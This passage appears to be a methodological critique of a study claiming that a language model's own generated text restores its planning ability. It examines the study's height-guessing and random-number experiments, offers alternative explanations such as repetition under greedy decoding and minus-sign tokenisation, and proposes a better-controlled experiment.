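### Could a repeating list give the same result?

Even a correct R² close to 1 needn't indicate a plan, because greedy decoding often leads to repetition. If a list settles into the cycle 172, 165, 180, 172, 165, 180, the third guess after any comma is the same as the guess just before that comma. A hidden state that contains only the latest guess would therefore predict the third guess perfectly. As more of the 69 lists fell into such cycles, R² would rise towards 1.

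Yan and colleagues chose this task because the guesses should be independent. But greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the starting height determines the rest of each list. A fair baseline would predict each guess from the preceding guesses alone. If it does as well as predicting from the hidden state, the experiment provides no evidence of planning.

The result also fits poorly with the idea that the plan moves towards what the prompt specified. The prompt specified people drawn at random, so in a list that followed it well, the guesses so far would barely help predict the third guess ahead. An R² close to 1 would mean the model was following the instruction less well as it went on.

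The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of self-generated text from the effect of length. Each later position has more guesses before it, and the model wrote nearly all of them. R² might have risen just as much if the researchers had supplied a list of real heights instead.

### Experiment 2: continuing a list of random numbers

The second experiment tested whether output starts biased and then recovers. Yan and colleagues drew 64 numbers from a bell curve and asked the same two models to continue the list with 64 more, without telling them the distribution. They then gave each model only the 64 numbers it had written and asked for another 64. They used seven bell curves with means from −50 to 50 and did 100 runs for each.

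The table shows the average of the first number the model wrote, either after the real samples or after its own.

| True mean | Llama, after real samples | Llama, after its own | Qwen, after real samples | Qwen, after its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.70 | 49.24 | 49.23 | 50.50 |
| 30 | 29.41 | 33.68 | 27.10 | 28.98 |
| 10 | −1.91 | 9.39 | 8.51 | 10.21 |
| 0 | −9.63 | −2.71 | −4.35 | −3.24 |
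| −10 | −14.53 | −14.28 | −14.26 | −13.04 |
| −30 | −31.84 | −34.29 | −29.52 | −29.12 |
| −50 | −47.67 | −49.84 | −50.86 | −50.37 |

After the real samples, the first number was usually too low. The following numbers moved back towards the true mean, sometimes overshooting it. Llama's first number differed significantly from the true mean in six of the seven conditions after real samples and in four after its own. For Qwen, the counts were four and two. Yan and colleagues conclude that self-generated context reduces the initial bias.

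Those counts don't test the difference between the two contexts. In 13 of the 14 comparisons, the standard errors were also larger after self-generated samples, so a bias of the same size was less likely to be statistically significant.

The direct comparisons are less favourable. For Llama, five of the seven differences between contexts were significant. After self-generated samples, the first number was closer to the true mean in three of these five cases and further away in the other two, at means of 30 and −30. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant, but all were upward. All seven would point the same way by chance only about once in 64 times, so there may be a small real effect. Averaged over the seven conditions, the distance from the true mean fell from 5.3 to 2.4 for Llama and from 2.2 to 1.3 for Qwen.

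The true mean is also the wrong standard for the second list, because the model was not given the original samples. If the model's own 64 numbers averaged 33, a good continuation would start near 33, not 30. A better comparison would use the average of the numbers in the model's context.

### A possible role for the minus sign

Yan and colleagues describe the first numbers as biased towards values around −30. If this bias comes from a prior centred there, and the prior and the data both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of their means. The weights should be the same in every condition, because the number of samples and their spread are the same. The bias should therefore grow in proportion to the distance between the data's mean and −30. But Llama's first number was 11.9 too low when the true mean was 10, and only 0.6 too low when it was 30.

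The minus sign may explain more of the pattern. If it is a separate token, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all negative numbers, while the probability of a positive number is split among separate tokens. A decoding rule that favours probable tokens will then choose the minus sign too often.

Suppose the true mean is 0, the standard deviation is 10 and the model's probabilities are exactly right. The minus sign has a probability of about 50 percent, while no positive number has a probability above 4 percent. A temperature of 0.5 raises the minus sign's probability to about 95 percent. If the true mean is 10, the same temperature raises it from about 16 percent to nearly 50 percent. If the true mean is 30, negative numbers are so rare that the effect disappears.

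Most of the largest biases did occur at means of 10, 0 and −10, where the samples include both signs. At a mean of 0, a model that always wrote a minus sign would produce first numbers averaging about −8, with a standard deviation of about 6. Llama's first numbers averaged −9.6 and, judging by the reported standard error, had a standard deviation of about 5.3. This explanation is a conjecture, because the paper doesn't give the temperature for this experiment. It also can't explain why Llama started 6.3 too low at a mean of 50.

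The recovery may come from models' tendency to compensate for earlier numbers in a list. Yan and colleagues interpret the overshooting as a sign that the model had planned the right sequence from the start. But a model that only balances each low number with a high one would also overshoot.

Zhao and colleagues describe the error in a model's list as its initial error, minus what the model gains by correcting itself, plus a drift that builds up over long lists. Under this description, a list can recover early even if unfamiliar language plays no role. Bell curves may also be hard for models in their own right. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gave models a random seed and an algorithm for turning it into random numbers. The models carried out the algorithm with over 90 percent accuracy for evenly spread numbers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was below 5 percent for a bell curve.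 The bell-curve algorithm usually needs two random numbers for each draw, and the second involves calculations with very large numbers.

### Are human prompts unfamiliar?

Yan and colleagues treat human text as unfamiliar to the model, whereas the usual worry about exposure bias is that the model's own text is unfamiliar. They cite evidence that models write differently from people and can sometimes recognise their own output. But a model with a distinctive style can still read human prompts well, just as a person can understand writers with very different styles.

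"Unfamiliar" could mean that the model gives a text low probability. In that sense, human text is often less familiar to a post-trained model than its own output. "Unfamiliar" could also mean unlike anything in the training data, but an ordinary human request probably isn't. The argument also depends on low probability making the model less certain about how to respond, which it need not do. For example, a strangely worded request for the capital of France has low probability but only one right answer.

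Neither experiment measured how familiar the contexts were. In Experiment 2, the supposedly unfamiliar samples came from a random number generator, not from human writing. The model also read similar human-written instructions before both lists. In Experiment 1, the instructions and the starting height were the only text the model hadn't written. The experiments therefore compare different lists of numbers more than natural language with a model's own language.

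### Does a model's own text make it more certain?

The account needs uncertainty to fall as self-generated text accumulates, but Cao and colleagues found that it rises in base models under plain sampling.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found a pattern closer to the one this account requires. They measured the branching factor, which expresses the average entropy of a model's own text as a number of equally probable tokens. Perplexity does the same for log loss. In base and post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the branching factor usually fell as the response got longer. Post-training lowered it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response.

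The decoding rule probably explains part of the disagreement. Yang, Li and Holtzman used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which removes many of the rare tokens that can derail a text, and calculated entropy after removing them. Cao and colleagues kept every token. Even in their study, entropy fell with a lower temperature and, in Qwen2.5, with instruction tuning. The studies also used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause.

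Yan and colleagues used post-trained models and, in at least the first experiment, greedy decoding. Both make uncertainty more likely to fall. Their premise may therefore hold for the models they tested, but because of post-training and decoding rather than a general gap between natural language and the learned distribution. If that gap were the cause, uncertainty should also fall in base models under plain sampling.

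In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's response with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. This shows that a surprising context can make a model less certain, and that its uncertainty tends to fall as it adds its own text. But random tokens are far stranger than a human prompt, and the branching factor also fell when the prompt was a random string. A closer test would compare self-generated text with human text of the same length on the same subject.

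Asvin G. and Lindsey came closer to this when they found that post-trained models, but not a base model, are more confident when predicting their own answers than other models' answers. This supports the premise for post-trained models, though the comparison didn't include text written by people.

Lower uncertainty also doesn't mean a better plan. A model that is repeating the same sentence is very certain about what comes next.

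### Other reasons for a short horizon

The first step of the argument relies on the theorem by Blondel and colleagues. That theorem doesn't show that a real model represents a particular response in advance, so there may be no hidden ability whose absence needs explaining. Several simpler explanations could account for a short horizon:

- **Random draws.** Under plain sampling, no hidden state can contain the results of later draws.
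- **Simple probes.** Even under greedy decoding, a simple probe can't usually reproduce the calculation that leads to a distant token.
- **Limited ability.** A model may be unable to look many steps ahead without writing the steps down.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) supports the last explanation. It tested models on planning problems that they had to solve without writing out the steps. Without examples in the prompt, the longest problems they could solve ranged from three steps for Qwen3-8B to five for GPT-5.4. Examples raised GPT-5.4's limit to seven. Fine-tuning should have made the prompts familiar, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still failed to learn four-step problems, and much larger models did only slightly better.

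The models seem to be limited partly by their ability to discover a strategy. After fine-tuning on the deepest problems they could learn, Qwen3-32B stayed above chance on problems up to three steps deeper, and GPT-4o up to four. The problems are artificial, so these results don't measure how far ahead the models plan when writing prose.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and also found a short planning horizon. Most of the context in a long chain is the model's own text, so Yan and colleagues' account predicts that the horizon should have grown, though it may have grown somewhat and still been short.

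The accuracy of Dong and colleagues' probes dips mid-response, which doesn't fit the account well either. A plan that starts out biased and gradually settles should become steadily easier for probes to read. The dip may be an artefact of how they trained the probes, so it is only slight evidence against the account.

Yan and colleagues also suggest that compromised planning may explain why models improve when they generate several answers and evaluate them. But choosing among several attempts would help any model that sometimes gets the answer right, whatever the reason for its mistakes.

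### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Yan and colleagues say their results may not extend to free text, which they call a major limitation. They posted the paper on 3 February 2026, and there appear to be no published replications or replies.

A better version of the height experiment would vary the source of the list separately from its length:

1. Researchers collect several hundred lists of 5 heights and several hundred of 30. Some contain real people's heights, some contain the model's own guesses and some contain another model's guesses. They also make shuffled copies of the model's own lists.
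2. They save the model's hidden state at the end of each list.
3. They draw 50 continuations of each list by plain sampling and average the third new height across them. This average is a fairer target than a single random draw.
4. They train a regression to predict the average from the hidden state and test it on lists it hasn't seen.
5. They train another regression that sees only the heights in the list, and measure how much better the hidden state does.

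The explanations make different predictions about that advantage:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model's own language restores planning | The advantage is larger after the model's own list than after real heights or another model's list of the same length |
| Any extra context helps | The advantage grows with length, whatever the source |
| Greedy lists fall into patterns | The rise appears only under greedy decoding, and the listed heights predict as well as the hidden state |
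| The model has a limited ability to look ahead | The source and the length make little difference |

The shuffled lists are a further check. The order of independent guesses carries no information, so shuffling should do little harm if the model relies mainly on how familiar the numbers are. If shuffling does a lot of harm, the model is probably following a pattern.

For free text, researchers could have a model rewrite human requests in its own words without changing their meaning. They would first check that the model gives the rewritten requests higher probability than the originals. They would then test whether its hidden states before the first word of the response predict the response's content better with the rewritten requests, as they should if Yan and colleagues are right. Because the response hasn't started, an improvement couldn't come from response text already written. Rewriting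 might also make the requests clearer, so the researchers would need to compare them with another model's rewrites that human readers find equally clear.

Because better prediction would not prove better planning, the last step would be to give the model requests for rhyming couplets and patch the hidden states that carry the rhyme. If familiar prompts restore planning, patching should change the words leading up to the rhyme more often after the model's own version of a request than after the human version.
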